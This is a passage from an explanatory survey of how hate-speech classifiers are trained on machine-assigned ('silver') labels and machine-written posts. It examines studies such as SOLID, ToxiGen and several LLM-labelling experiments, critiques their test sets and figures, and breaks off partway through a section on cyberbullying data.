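The confidence threshold in step 3 controls how many posts enter the training set. The Ruritanian post, with a 93% chance of hate, would pass a threshold of 0.80 but not one of 0.99. A higher threshold usually means fewer wrong labels, but the student learns less because the teacher already classifies the remaining posts with high confidence. The threshold also doesn't remove posts that the teacher confidently mislabels, and the next round of training may reinforce those mistakes.

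Step 4 needs care when hate is rare, because balancing the classes gives the student plenty of posts labelled "hateful" without making those labels correct. The earlier example classifier had a precision of under 4% on a random stream, so more than 96% of the posts in its "hateful" class would be harmless. A strict threshold would presumably remove many of these false alarms, though how many depends on the teacher.

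### Co-training

Co-training uses two or more classifiers, so that one can supply labels that another would have got wrong. Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced it in 1998. In the classic form, each classifier sees a different part of the data, for example the text of a post and the replies to it:

1. Train one classifier on the text of the gold posts and another on the replies to them.
2. Have each classifier label the unlabelled posts.
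3. Add each classifier's most confident labels to the training data for the other.
4. Retrain both and repeat.

The two parts should be independent once the true class is known. If both classifiers make the same mistakes, the second adds little.

Most hate-speech datasets contain only the text, so researchers often use democratic co-training instead. Different types of classifier take the same text as input, and their combined predictions provide the label. This assumes that different types of model make different mistakes, which is harder to defend when they all learn from the same gold posts.

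### SOLID

The largest early test of this idea on abusive language was SOLID, which extended OLID from about 14,000 tweets to more than nine million. Both datasets have three levels of labels:

- Level A records whether a tweet is offensive, which includes any profanity.
- Level B records whether an offensive tweet has a target.
- Level C records whether the target is an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation.

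Hate speech falls mainly under "group" at level C. Gold labels become scarce at the lower levels. Of OLID's 4,640 offensive tweets, only 551 have no target, 1,152 are aimed at a group and 430 are aimed at something else.

In 2019 Rosenthal and colleagues collected over 12 million tweets by searching for the 20 most common English words, such as "the" and "of", to avoid the bias of OLID's keywords. They set about three million aside for testing and labelled the rest with four models trained on OLID:

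- PMI, a method that counts which words and word pairs are unusually common in each class
- FastText, a shallow neural network that also looks at parts of words
- an LSTM, a neural network that processes a text word by word
- BERT

Each model scored every tweet, and the dataset records the average and standard deviation of the four scores. For the tweet "His kissing days are over, he's a pelican now!", the four probabilities of offence were 0.66, 0.30, 0.57 and 0.52, giving an average of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.13. That average would narrowly classify the tweet as offensive, but a person labelled it not offensive.

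Filters on the average and the spread remove many such cases. For training at level A, Rosenthal and colleagues used only tweets with an average below 0.20 or above 0.70, which excluded the pelican tweet. Only tweets that all four models classified as offensive went on to level B, and only those that were probably targeted, with a spread below 0.25, went on to level C.

In the published training set, 1.4 million tweets (16%) are labelled offensive, far above the rate of under 3% that the same paper reports for random tweets. Counting all profanity as offensive may explain part of the gap, and false positives may explain some of the rest.

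The next table shows macro-F1 on OLID's own hand-labelled test set, with and without SOLID in the training data.

| Level | BERT, gold only | BERT, gold and SOLID | FastText, gold only | FastText, gold and SOLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: offensive or not | 0.816 | 0.809 | 0.662 | 0.720 |
| B: targeted or not | 0.687 | 0.729 | 0.470 | 0.591 |
| C: type of target | 0.589 | 0.643 | 0.590 | 0.515 |

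SOLID didn't help BERT where gold labels were plentiful, although it did help the much weaker FastText. It raised BERT's score by 4.2 points at level B and 5.4 at level C, where gold labels were scarce. To save computation, Rosenthal and colleagues trained BERT on a sample of only 20,000 SOLID tweets at levels A and B, and found that using more did not help. The order in which BERT saw the gold and silver tweets also affected its performance.

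The gain at level B is uncertain because only 27 tweets in that test had no target. Elsewhere in the paper, BERT trained on OLID alone scores 0.705 at this level instead of 0.687, which would nearly halve the gain. On a larger test set that Rosenthal and colleagues built from held-out tweets, BERT's score rose from 0.559 to 0.666 at level B and from 0.627 to 0.645 at level C. People labelled all the offensive tweets in that set, so these results support the claim that SOLID helps where gold labels are scarce.

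### What the SOLID test set measures

At level A the larger test set is much less trustworthy. Rosenthal and colleagues sorted its 5,993 tweets by what the four models had predicted and how confidently. Five annotators agreed almost perfectly on 48 trial tweets, and after that one person labelled each tweet. The counts show how often the silver labels were wrong:

| Silver label | Tweets | Wrong according to annotators |
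|---|---|---|
| Offensive, confident | 2,380 | 193 (8%) |
| Offensive, less confident | 835 | 165 (20%) |
| Not offensive, less confident | 278 | 145 (52%) |
| Not offensive, confident | 2,500 | not checked |

The paper's text gives the error rate for the less confident "offensive" labels as 25%, but 165 out of 835 is 20%. Confidence clearly helped predict whether a label was correct, at least for the "offensive" labels. Only about half of the less confident "not offensive" labels were correct.

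The paper reports 3,493 hand-annotated tweets, which matches the total of the first three rows. It describes the other 2,500 as a random set of confidently "not offensive" tweets, added to complete the test. Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 12*, an overview of a contest that used SOLID, confirm that 2,500 such tweets went into the test data "without further annotation". So 42% of the labels in the larger test set, and 84% of its "not offensive" labels, are silver labels from the four models.

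This favours classifiers that resemble those models. A BERT trained on OLID will nearly always give the same label that another BERT trained on OLID helped to assign, and this counts as correct. If one of the 2,500 tweets is in fact offensive, a classifier that labels it correctly loses points.

The counts in the table show how large the effect could be. The four models' own labels have a macro-F1 of 0.92 on the full test set, but only 0.63 on the 3,493 hand-labelled tweets. The lower figure understates the models' performance because it leaves out the harmless tweets that are easiest to recognise, and most of the other 2,500 tweets probably are harmless. Still, BERT's 0.922 on this test doesn't show that it detects offence better than its 0.816 on OLID suggests.

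The contest has the same problem. Of the 87 teams in the English track, 58 used SOLID, and another six tried it but saw no benefit. The best score for detecting offensive tweets rose from 0.829 in 2019 to 0.92 in 2020, and Zampieri and colleagues suggest that SOLID helped. However, 2,500 of the 3,897 test tweets in 2020 had unchecked silver labels, so the scores from the two years aren't comparable.

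Rosenthal and colleagues also tested a rule that called a tweet offensive if it contained any of 22 curse words, among them "damn", "idiot" and "wtf". On the "easy" tweets, which the four models had labelled confidently, the rule reached an F1 of 0.936. FastText trained on OLID scored the same, and BERT scored 0.983. On the "hard" tweets the rule scored 0.580, slightly better than the 0.570 BERT scored with SOLID added to its training data.

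They conclude that both classifiers probably rely too much on curse words. Just over half of the easy tweets are the 2,500 unchecked ones, so the 0.936 partly measures how well the list agrees with the four models. That makes the result more worrying for silver data, because it suggests that a short list of swear words could reproduce much of what four different models contributed to the confident labels. Such labels would help little in finding hate that contains no swearing.

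### Later self-training studies

Leite and colleagues tested their self-training loop with five encoder classifiers on two gold sets, OLID and ConvAbuse, a set of conversations in which some users abuse chatbots. They used 365,456 random tweets as the unlabelled posts. Self-training raised average macro-F1 in all ten cases, by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. On OLID, BERT rose from 77.2 to 78.7, and the small DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, matched a gold-trained BERT five times its size. Scores rose about as much on ConvAbuse as on OLID, even though the ConvAbuse texts look nothing like the tweets.

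These gains are consistent but small. Every OLID score in the study, with or without self-training, is below the 81.6 that Rosenthal and colleagues' BERT reached when trained on gold data alone. Careful training on the gold set may therefore improve scores more than several rounds of self-training.

Leite and colleagues also tried adding an altered copy of each silver tweet, with the same label as the original. They translated tweets into German and back, replaced words with synonyms, or swapped neighbouring words. Adding altered copies works in other fields, but here it mostly failed to beat plain self-training. A classifier trained on gold data gave the original and the copy different labels in about 23% of cases. One translation turned "what the fuck" into "what the hell", and the classifier no longer labelled the tweet offensive.

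Alsafari and Sadaoui (2021), in *Ensemble-based Semi-Supervised Learning for Hate Speech Detection*, combined three classifiers for Arabic. They started with 3,738 gold tweets and had each classifier label a million more. They compared several ways of selecting labels, including a majority vote that required at least two classifiers to agree with confidence above a threshold. They then retrained each classifier once on the gold tweets and the selected ones.

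| Training data | Silver tweets | SVM | CNN | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 0 | 86.46 | 88.24 | 87.25 |
| Majority vote, threshold 0.999 | 15,405 | 86.14 | 89.48 | 89.30 |
| Average score, threshold 0.99 | 27,233 | 85.55 | 89.95 | 89.98 |
| Majority vote, threshold 0.99 | 62,534 | 86.44 | 90.20 | 89.34 |

The two neural networks, a CNN and a BiLSTM, gained two to three percentage points in macro-F1. The SVM, an older type of classifier that used counts of words and letter sequences, did not improve. Lowering the threshold from 0.999 to 0.99 helped both networks, probably because it let in far more tweets with little loss of accuracy.

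On the 1,602 test tweets, the best CNN correctly classified 21 more hateful tweets and six more clean ones than the version trained only on gold data. Alsafari and Sadaoui compared their selection methods on the same test set, so the best result is probably slightly inflated. About a third of the gold tweets were hateful, and the test tweets came from the same collection, so the study can't show how well the classifiers would work on a random stream of tweets.

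Ludwig, Alves Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Dynamics of Semi-Supervised Hate Speech Detection*, asked when self-training works with very few gold labels. Their teacher, the encoder classifier XLM-RoBERTa, had only 200 gold posts to train on, half of them hateful. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.76 for the best model trained on all of the roughly 31,000 gold posts in the dataset. They hid the labels of the remaining posts, had the teacher predict them, and trained a student on these pseudo-labels. Since they knew the true labels, they could check every pseudo-label and control the share of hate among the unlabelled posts.

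They compared two ways of choosing pseudo-labels. One kept every post that the teacher labelled with a confidence above 0.80. The other kept the most confident 10% of each predicted class, so if the teacher labelled 300 of 1,000 posts hateful, it kept 30 of those and 70 of the others. The second method always keeps some posts labelled hateful, even if the teacher rarely assigns that label with high confidence.

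That matters because the teacher was biased towards "normal", despite its balanced training set. It predicted that class more often, more confidently and more accurately. With the fixed threshold, the student's performance was fairly stable when 10% to 50% of the unlabelled posts were hateful. When the share was higher, performance fell, in some cases below that of a model trained on the 200 gold posts alone. As hate became more common, fewer posts passed the threshold and more of their labels were wrong. Taking the top 10% of each class worked best when the unlabelled posts were evenly split between hateful and normal.

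The teacher did not make more high-confidence "hateful" predictions for posts that people had rated as more hateful, although it mislabelled fewer of them as normal. A confidence threshold therefore can't be relied on to select the posts people consider most hateful.

Ludwig and colleagues recommend a fixed threshold when the gold and unlabelled posts come from the same source, and a fixed share of each class when they don't. The first recommendation fits their results, though they never tested data with less than 10% hate, and less than 1% of random tweets are hateful. The second is more speculative because all their posts came from one dataset. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) studies the harder case of adapting a hate-speech classifier from one dataset to another on a limited budget.

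## How does a large language model label posts?

The methods in the last section need either hand-written rules or an already trained classifier. A large language model can instead label posts from written instructions, without labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot labelling. The team still has to make many small choices, several of which change the labels.

### The procedure

Suppose a team has expert guidelines and a few hundred gold posts, and wants silver labels for 50,000 more. It would typically take these steps:

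1. **Choose the posts.** A random sample keeps the natural share of hate but contains very little of it. A search for posts that resemble known hate finds more, but favours the kinds of hate the team already has.
2. **Turn the guidelines into a prompt.** The prompt gives the definition, the protected groups and any exceptions, and sometimes a few labelled examples.
3. **Ask for a fixed answer**, such as "1" for hateful and "2" for not hateful, so that a program can read it.
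4. **Read off a label or a probability.**
5. **Set aside unusable answers**, such as refusals, and perhaps uncertain ones too.

The probability in step 4 comes from the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of one). If it gives "1" a probability of 0.55 and "2" a probability of 0.35 for the Ruritanian post, the probability of hate is 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.35), or 0.61. The team can round this to "hateful" or keep it as a soft label. Some commercial services don't provide token probabilities, so researchers prompt the model to include a confidence score in its written answer. That score may not match the token probabilities.

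Invalid answers used to be common but have almost disappeared. *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023) asked models to answer "yes", "no" or "unclear", and WizardLM, an open model with 13 billion parameters, gave some other answer 28.5% of the time. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) collected 756,000 answers from seven models and had to discard only one.

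### What the definition changes

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, broke 20 published definitions into 14 elements, such as the target, the possible consequences and a note that hate can be implicit. They recombined most of these elements into new definitions and put the new definitions into prompts for three small models released between 2022 and 2024. One of their tests was HateCheck, a set of short artificial posts sorted by the kind of hate they contain or imitate. The table shows macro-F1 on HateCheck.

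| Model | No definition | HateCheck's own definition | Best recombined definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |

Llama 3 did best with no definition of hate speech in the prompt, possibly because its training data included HateCheck. Flan-T5 and Mistral both did better with a definition. A fuller description of the target helped Flan-T5, while Mistral needed extra clauses, especially one on implicit hate.

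Adding a single clause to the prompt had fairly predictable effects. A clause stating that attacks on someone's personality or opinions are not hate speech reduced Mistral's error rate on harmless posts that look hateful from 35% to 23%, but raised its error rate on hateful posts with disguised spelling from 21% to 29%. A clause on irony and coded language reduced errors on both kinds of post. A team that finds a recurring error in its silver labels can therefore try adding a clause about it, as long as it checks other kinds of post for new errors.

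Some errors are harder to remove. Llama 3 misclassified 94% of one group of posts that oppose hate, such as those that quote a hateful sentence and call anyone who says it a bigot. A student model trained on such labels could learn to flag posts that defend Ruritanians as hateful.

The definition of hate speech in the prompt also has to match the one used for the gold labels. Otherwise, the model can follow the prompt correctly and still produce labels that are wrong for the task.

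### Examples and explanations

In few-shot labelling, the prompt includes a few gold posts with their labels. *AHA-Memes* tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that reads both images and text. Without examples, its macro-F1 on Arabic memes was 0.643. Five randomly chosen examples hardly helped (0.648), but five similar to the meme being labelled raised the score to 0.708, mostly because the model missed fewer hateful memes. A single similar example lowered it to 0.574. Fine-tuning the same model on 3,500 gold memes raised the score to 0.768, higher than any prompt did, so a team with that many gold labels may get the best results by training its labelling model first.

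Asking a model to explain its label has had mixed results. In the same study, GPT-5's score rose from 0.628 to 0.647 when it reasoned in Arabic before answering, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 0.711 to 0.726, but the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly worse. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's macro-F1 on individual legal definitions fell from 45.4 to 31.8. Their prompt asked for the answer before the reason, so the explanation could not improve the answer.

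### How the wording of the task moves the labels

Reiter and colleagues measured how much the labels depend on choices that most teams would consider minor. They gave seven models the same 3,000 tweets, with the same definitions, in 12 versions of the task. The versions differed in three ways:

- whether the model judged offensive language and hate speech separately or together, and in which order
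- whether it saw one tweet at a time or six
- whether it had to state its confidence

Across all combinations of model and version, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% (435 to 1,590 tweets). The choice of model had the largest average effect. GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech, while the older GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%.

The form of the question also affected the labels, in ways that are hard to predict. Showing six tweets at once raised the share of tweets labelled as hate for three models and lowered it for four. Asking about offensive language first, in the same prompt, raised that share by an average of 2.3 percentage points compared with separate prompts. Human annotators can't serve as a guide, because people labelled fewer tweets offensive when asked both questions together, while the models labelled more.

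Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal the problem. Three runs of one model on one prompt version agreed almost perfectly (median kappa 0.91). Between versions, a model's agreement with itself fell to 0.76, and its agreement with the majority of human annotators was only 0.54. Reiter and colleagues did not train classifiers on the labels, so they can't say how much of this variation a classifier trained on them would pick up. But a team that tries only one prompt can't tell whether its silver set is near the low or the high end of the range.

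One response is to split the judgement into steps, as the German TikTok study did with a two-question prompt. Another is to average the answers to several prompts, as many as ten in one case.

### What to do with uncertain answers

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide for the many teams that want to drop the labels most likely to be wrong. In the study by Reiter and colleagues, a model's stated confidence differed from how often it gave the same label in other versions of the task by an average of 5 or 6 percentage points. The gap was 16 points when measured against a single human annotator's hate-speech labels. Asking for confidence also changed the labels, and models reported lower confidence when given six tweets at a time.

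In *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) used a language model alongside human annotators to label claims from a white-supremacist forum by whether they deserved fact-checking, which is a different task from detecting hate. A person labelled each claim once, and the model labelled it three times. If the model's three answers all differed, or its majority answer contradicted the person's, a second person decided without knowing which label came from the model. This saves a second expert reading for many claims, but a person still has to read every claim, so the method produces gold labels with less expert work rather than silver labels.

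To check silver labels, a team could run the model several times on each post and have a person review only the posts whose labels differ between runs. The high agreement between runs suggests that this would catch few errors, because a model that mislabels a post usually gives it the same wrong label each time.

### Labelling under eleven legal definitions

Luo and colleagues went through the whole procedure with unusually demanding guidelines. Their ten law students, whose agreement came up earlier, judged posts under eleven definitions:

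- two sections of the Canadian Criminal Code, on advocating genocide and on inciting hatred in public
- the human rights codes of four Canadian provinces and territories
- the hate-speech policies of Twitter, Reddit, YouTube, Meta and TikTok

A post counted as a violation if it broke at least one of the rules. At least three students judged each post as "violates", "does not violate" or "unclear", and the majority judgment became its label.

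The first round covered 488 posts from existing datasets, most of them news-site comments that already had a high toxicity score. Only 22 (4.5%) were violations, and another 28 were unclear. The definitions were much narrower than those used for the earlier labels. The students found no violations among the 30 posts from two datasets on implicit hate and replies to hate, although 16 of the 30 had been labelled "hateful". The writer of one of these posts asked how anyone could give a loan to a person who might be deported. Luo and colleagues considered this discriminatory but not hate speech in the legal sense, because it didn't directly insult or dehumanise anyone.

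Because 22 violations are too few to train or test a classifier, the students edited harmless or borderline posts until they broke one of the definitions. The students found this difficult, and for later posts they had to keep at least half of the original text. Two more students checked each edited post. With these edits and some further posts from HateXplain, the set grew to 704 posts, of which 165 were violations and 38 unclear. Most of the violations therefore come from law students' edits or from a dataset chosen because it contained many violations, and they may be easier to recognise than those that people normally post online.

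Luo and colleagues collected 7.8 million Reddit posts from 2022 from 20 communities, half of them known for toxic language. They selected posts that resembled at least one known violation, using cosine similarity with a cut-off of 0.55. Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of two texts and is 1 when the representations point in the same direction. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 then labelled a silver set of 2,007 posts. The prompt contained all eleven definitions with their protected groups and asked for "yes", "no" or "unclear".

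Putting all eleven definitions in one prompt was cheaper than asking about each separately, and it also seemed to work better. GPT-3.5 classified 27% of posts correctly with one definition at a time and 77% with all eleven together, partly because its answer was "unclear" less often. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the separate prompts, because Luo and colleagues combined those eleven answers by majority vote, even though breaking a single definition was enough to make a post a violation.

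### Did the silver labels help?

Luo and colleagues used the silver set to train RoBERTa-Large, an encoder classifier with 355 million parameters. They trained one version directly on GPT-4's labels and another by self-training, in which each round trained RoBERTa on its own 1,000 most confident labels. They report that self-training with silver data improved performance significantly, and conclude that GPT-4's labels are generally high quality.

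A classifier that always gives the same answer is a useful baseline for testing this claim. The full gold set has 2,204 posts, including 1,500 "easy negatives" that Luo and colleagues added, which are Reddit posts with little similarity to any known violation. Nobody seems to have read these, since the students made only about 2,100 individual judgements, or three for each of the other 704 posts. In the full set, 2,001 posts are labelled "no", 165 are violations and 38 are unclear.

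The paper does not describe splitting the gold posts into training and test sets, but its scores are consistent with testing on all 2,204. In the table, micro-F1 is the share of posts classified correctly. The scores for the two constant answers, which give every post the same label, are calculated from the counts above.

| | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, prompted without silver data | 8.5 | 5.4 |
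| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-4's labels | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Always "unclear" | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| RoBERTa, self-trained | 90.1 | 32.0 |
| Always "no" | 90.8 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4 | 92.5 | 41.4 |

The self-trained model scores almost the same as a program that always predicts "no". Its macro-recall is 33.3%, the same as that program's (100% on one class and 0% on the other two). All its published scores are consistent with a model that predicted "violates" 17 times and was right once, which would mean it missed 164 of the 165 violations. It scored zero on identifying which definitions a post violated, which Luo and colleagues attribute to having too few violations of each definition.

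The apparent improvement came from RoBERTa changing the answer it gave nearly every time. Before self-training, it mostly gave a wrong answer, and afterwards it gave the most common one. This doesn't show that RoBERTa learned to find violations or that GPT-4's labels were good. The version trained directly on those labels is a more relevant test, and it apparently answered "unclear" to everything.

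That failure doesn't prove that the labels were bad either, since a student model can fail on good labels if they include too few violations. GPT-4's own results are more informative: on individual definitions, when it also had to give reasons, it found 68% of the violations, but only 44% of the violations it reported were real. Its labels would have contained a useful signal along with many false alarms.

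### Bangla comments

The 2023 version of GPT-4 is long out of date, and recent studies of label quality often test older models too. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1 and several versions of Llama and Gemini up to Gemini 2.0. The models labelled 5,000 comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, half of them hateful. Three graduate students had provided the gold labels by majority vote.

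The models labeled posts poorly, and several large ones had F1 scores below 45%. Larger models did not always do better. Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, was more consistent than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The prompts also gave each model an identity, such as a female annotator, a Muslim or a journalist. Under a fixed definition, this should not change a comment's label. But GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 31% of its labels when the prompt changed from "journalist" to "not journalist". Qwen 2.5 changed fewer than 1% when the prompt switched between "female" and "not female". It is probably safest to leave such identities out of the prompt, unless the aim is to imitate different readers.

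The models gave plausible explanations despite their low scores. Most of their reasons closely resembled the students', even when the label was wrong, so a fluent explanation is no reason to trust a silver label. The resemblance also doesn't show that the models reasoned well, because, as Hasan and colleagues note, the similarity measures they used tend to give high scores to almost everything.

Part of the problem was that the models had to choose among six labels, some of which overlap, such as "offensive", "harmful" and "violence". One comment called for a named official to be beaten with shoes. Its gold label was "violence", but "harmful" would also have been reasonable. Scores rose when Hasan and colleagues cut the labels from six to two, and removing "offensive" helped most. A team that needs a classifier only to detect hateful posts should probably ask the model only whether each post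 is hateful.

The study's F1 scores also warrant some caution. In the test of prompt wording, o1 and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored above 75%, but in the main comparison DeepSeek scored only a little above 44% for one of the same identities. The study is better evidence that these older models were unstable in Bangla than that they reached any particular level of accuracy, and it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

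### 66,000 Arabic memes

*AHA-Memes* used a much newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, for its silver labels, but nobody checked them against gold labels. The nearest available evidence comes from related models, which the same team tested on 1,000 gold memes, 337 of them hateful:

| Model, without examples | Share of hateful memes found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 74% |
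| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10% | 69% |

All three missed most of the hate. When Gemini 2.5 Pro missed a meme, it had often read the Arabic and understood the image correctly but mistaken a sectarian or misogynistic attack for humour. If Gemini 3.1 Pro makes the same mistake, its silver set contains hateful memes labelled "not hateful", and a student model could learn to overlook the implicit hate that is hardest to find.

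We can't tell from the gold results how many such memes there are. The accuracy and recall of Gemini 2.5 Pro imply that it wrongly flagged about 43 of the 663 harmless gold memes, or 6.5%. At that rate it would have wrongly flagged more than 4,000 memes in the silver set, but Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged only 580 in total. Either the newer model had a much higher threshold for calling a meme hateful, or the silver memes were much easier to label. Easier memes are probably at least part of the explanation, because the team had used another model, Gemma 3, to pick likely hateful memes for the gold set before Gemini labelled the rest.

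The silver labels also follow a different definition from the gold ones. The human annotators' guidelines list protected characteristics such as religion, nationality and gender, and exclude attacks on groups that themselves spread hate, such as terrorist organisations. Gemini's prompt adds political and social groups to the list and leaves out the exception. This difference could matter because political attacks can make up a large part of what a broad definition counts as hate, as they did among the German tweets in *HateDay*. In the same prompt, Gemini also had to report each meme's dialect, sentiment, topic and other features. Reiter and colleagues found that even one additional question can shift labels.

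The team sensibly offers the silver set for weakly supervised training and not for evaluation. Before training on it, a user could have people label a few hundred of the memes, including many that Gemini labeled harmless.

### Labels from four models

Several models together may label posts more reliably than one. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) had four open models from 2023 and 2024 label 240,647 texts from web forums, blogs and similar pages in German, English and Vietnamese. This took about 22 hours on one graphics card, while a person reading 100 texts an hour would need about 2,400 hours.

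The share of texts labelled as hate varied widely between models. It was 0.19% for Llama 3.1 and 6.03% for Gemma 2. Differences in training may explain some of this gap. Kath and colleagues cite research in which models trained mainly to follow instructions, such as Flan-T5, labelled too few texts as abusive, while models tuned on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too many. The prompt used by Dang and colleagues probably also contributed, since it gave no definition and put hateful, offensive, toxic and sexist texts into one class.

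Dang and colleagues combined the four models' probabilities in three ways. For example, the models might give the Ruritanian post probabilities of 0.95, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10 of being hateful.

- **Vote.** A text is hateful if at least two of the four models give it a probability above 0.5. The Ruritanian post has two such votes, so it is hateful.
- **Mean.** The average probability decides. Here it is 0.46, so the post is not hateful.
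- **Learned combination.** A small program called LightGBM learns from gold posts how much to trust each model and where to set the cut-offs. If the model that said 0.95 often raises false alarms, its answer will count for less.

They then fine-tuned two student models on the results and tested them on sixteen gold datasets, including some in Spanish, which was not in the training data. The table shows macro-F1 over all the test posts.

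| Training data | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 54.8 | 76.1 |
| Silver only, vote | 56.5 | 72.8 |
| Silver only, mean | 56.9 | 75.9 |
| Silver only, learned combination | 63.1 | 75.1 |
| Gold and silver, learned combination | 65.4 | 76.7 |

Adding silver data improved the small student by 10.6 points and the large one, Qwen 2.5, by only 0.6. This is to be expected, because Qwen 2.5 was one of the four teachers and had little to learn from the other three, which were smaller. Weighting the teachers mattered more than having several of them. For the small student, the vote and the mean were only about two points better than gold labels alone, while the learned combination was eight points better. The combination was trained on the gold sets, so even the "silver only" student benefited indirectly from human labels.

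Even with silver labels, the small student, Llama 3.2, scored 65.4, well below the 71.6 that BERT reached with the same gold data alone. BERT has about a tenth as many parameters. Adding about 46,000 texts labelled by Qwen 2.5 raised BERT's score to 75.2.

BERT's score rose by 8.5 points on the English test sets but fell by 3.5 on the German ones and by 1.2 on the Vietnamese one. The mix of labels may explain part of this difference. Qwen had marked 65% of the English silver texts as hateful or offensive, but only 13% of the German ones and 8% of the Vietnamese. There were more than twice as many German silver texts as English ones, but fewer than half as many were marked hateful or offensive.

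## Can machines write the training posts as well?

Labelling can only identify hateful posts already in a collection, and most collections contain very few. A team can instead have a language model write as many hateful and harmless posts as needed.

In silver labelling, a machine labels a real post. To generate training posts, the team instead chooses the label first, say "hateful, about nationality", and the machine writes a post to fit it. The label is wrong if the post doesn't fit. For example, a model asked for a hateful post about Ruritanians might write "Ruritanian trains often run late", which would enter the training set as "hateful" unless a person or program removed it.

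### How machines write posts

Researchers mostly use three methods:

- **Tuning a generator.** The team fine-tunes a language model on its gold posts, with either one model per class or a single model that sees each post's label beside the text. The tuned model then writes new posts in a similar style.
- **Prompting.** The team gives an untuned model an instruction, usually with a few gold posts of the class it wants. It may also name the group that the post should be about.
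- **Rewriting.** A model rewords each gold post, and the new version keeps the old label.

Tuning will probably keep the output close to the original posts, which is a drawback if the aim is variety. It also takes more computing power than prompting.

Most teams then filter the output with a classifier trained on the gold posts, keeping only the texts whose predicted label matches the intended one. This removes many texts that don't fit their intended label, but it also removes the hateful texts that the classifier can't yet recognise, which are probably the ones the student would have learned most from.

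### A million texts from GPT-2

In *Towards Hate Speech Detection at Large via Deep Generative Modeling*, Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on five hate-speech datasets, each with at most 4,217 hateful posts. They made two models from each dataset, one to generate hate speech and one to generate non-hateful text. Each of the ten models generated 600,000 short texts. BERT scored these texts, and the best 100,000 from each model went into a corpus of one million.

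The team read 1,000 of these texts and judged 65% of the texts labeled "hate" to be hateful and 86% of the others to be harmless. So about a third of the "hate" labels were wrong, even among the best-scoring sixth of the texts.

The texts still helped a small neural network detect more hate. On the five datasets combined, recall on hate rose from 0.43 to 0.64 and F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.68, but precision fell from 0.90 to 0.72. When the network was trained on one dataset and tested on another, average recall rose from 0.15 to 0.43, although recall fell in two of the ten pairings.

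Some of this gain may have little to do with what GPT-2 wrote. The original training sets were mostly harmless posts, and the team added equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. A network trained on a larger share of hateful posts will usually flag more posts. The study did not compare the generated texts with extra copies of the real hateful posts, which would have been a fair test.

In a follow-up, *Character-level HyperNetworks for Hate Speech Detection*, Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021) enlarged the corpus to ten million texts. Every classifier they tested improved, including BERT, mainly in recall. Networks with only tens of thousands of parameters kept improving up to one or two million texts and sometimes beat much larger models.

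### ToxiGen

Classifiers often flag harmless mentions of minorities and miss hate that contains no swearing. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) aimed to correct both faults, which come partly from the training data. In one earlier dataset, over 93% of the posts that mentioned Jewish people were toxic, so a classifier could learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of hate.

ToxiGen prompted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with example sentences about 13 groups. Each group had 20 to 50 toxic examples and 20 to 50 harmless ones, some of them selected from the model's own output. The dataset has 274,186 statements, about half meant to be toxic and half harmless for every group, and 98.2% contain no slurs or profanity. To make the set harder, about 5% of the statements were generated with an existing toxicity classifier steering GPT-3 towards text that the classifier would misclassify.

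Three crowd workers rated each of 792 statements. For 90.5% of the statements, at least two of the three thought a human had written them. The paper also reports that 94.5% of toxic examples are hate speech. This figure covers only statements that the raters had already found toxic, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the labels.

A smaller check tested the labels. Raters found 42 of 62 statements (68%) toxic when GPT-3 wrote them from toxic examples by the ordinary method. They judged 60 of the 63 statements meant to be harmless to be so. If the 68% rate held for the whole dataset, more than 40,000 "toxic" labels would be wrong, though 62 statements are a small sample for such an estimate. When the classifier guided the writing, raters found only 25 of 62 statements toxic.

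Hartvigsen and colleagues trained on the intended labels anyway. The ROC AUC of HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language, rose from 0.60 to 0.71, 0.60 to 0.67 and 0.47 to 0.66 on three sets of human-written posts, and from 0.57 to 0.96 on ToxiGen's own test statements. The classifier evidently learned GPT-3's writing much better than people's. Its starting scores were also close to chance, which left plenty of room to improve, and the study doesn't show how much the same number of real posts would have raised them.

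### Real messages or invented ones?

The most direct comparison between silver labels and synthetic posts concerns cyberbullying, which need not target a protected group. For *Synthetic vs. Gold* (2025), Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues worked with a company that makes child-protection software for phones. Running a large model on every message would cost too much, and children's real messages are legally and ethically hard to obtain.

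They used 2,192 WhatsApp messages in which Italian students had acted out bullying, in English translation. Experts had labelled 30.3% of the messages harmful. The team trained BERT in three ways:

1. on the real messages with the experts' labels
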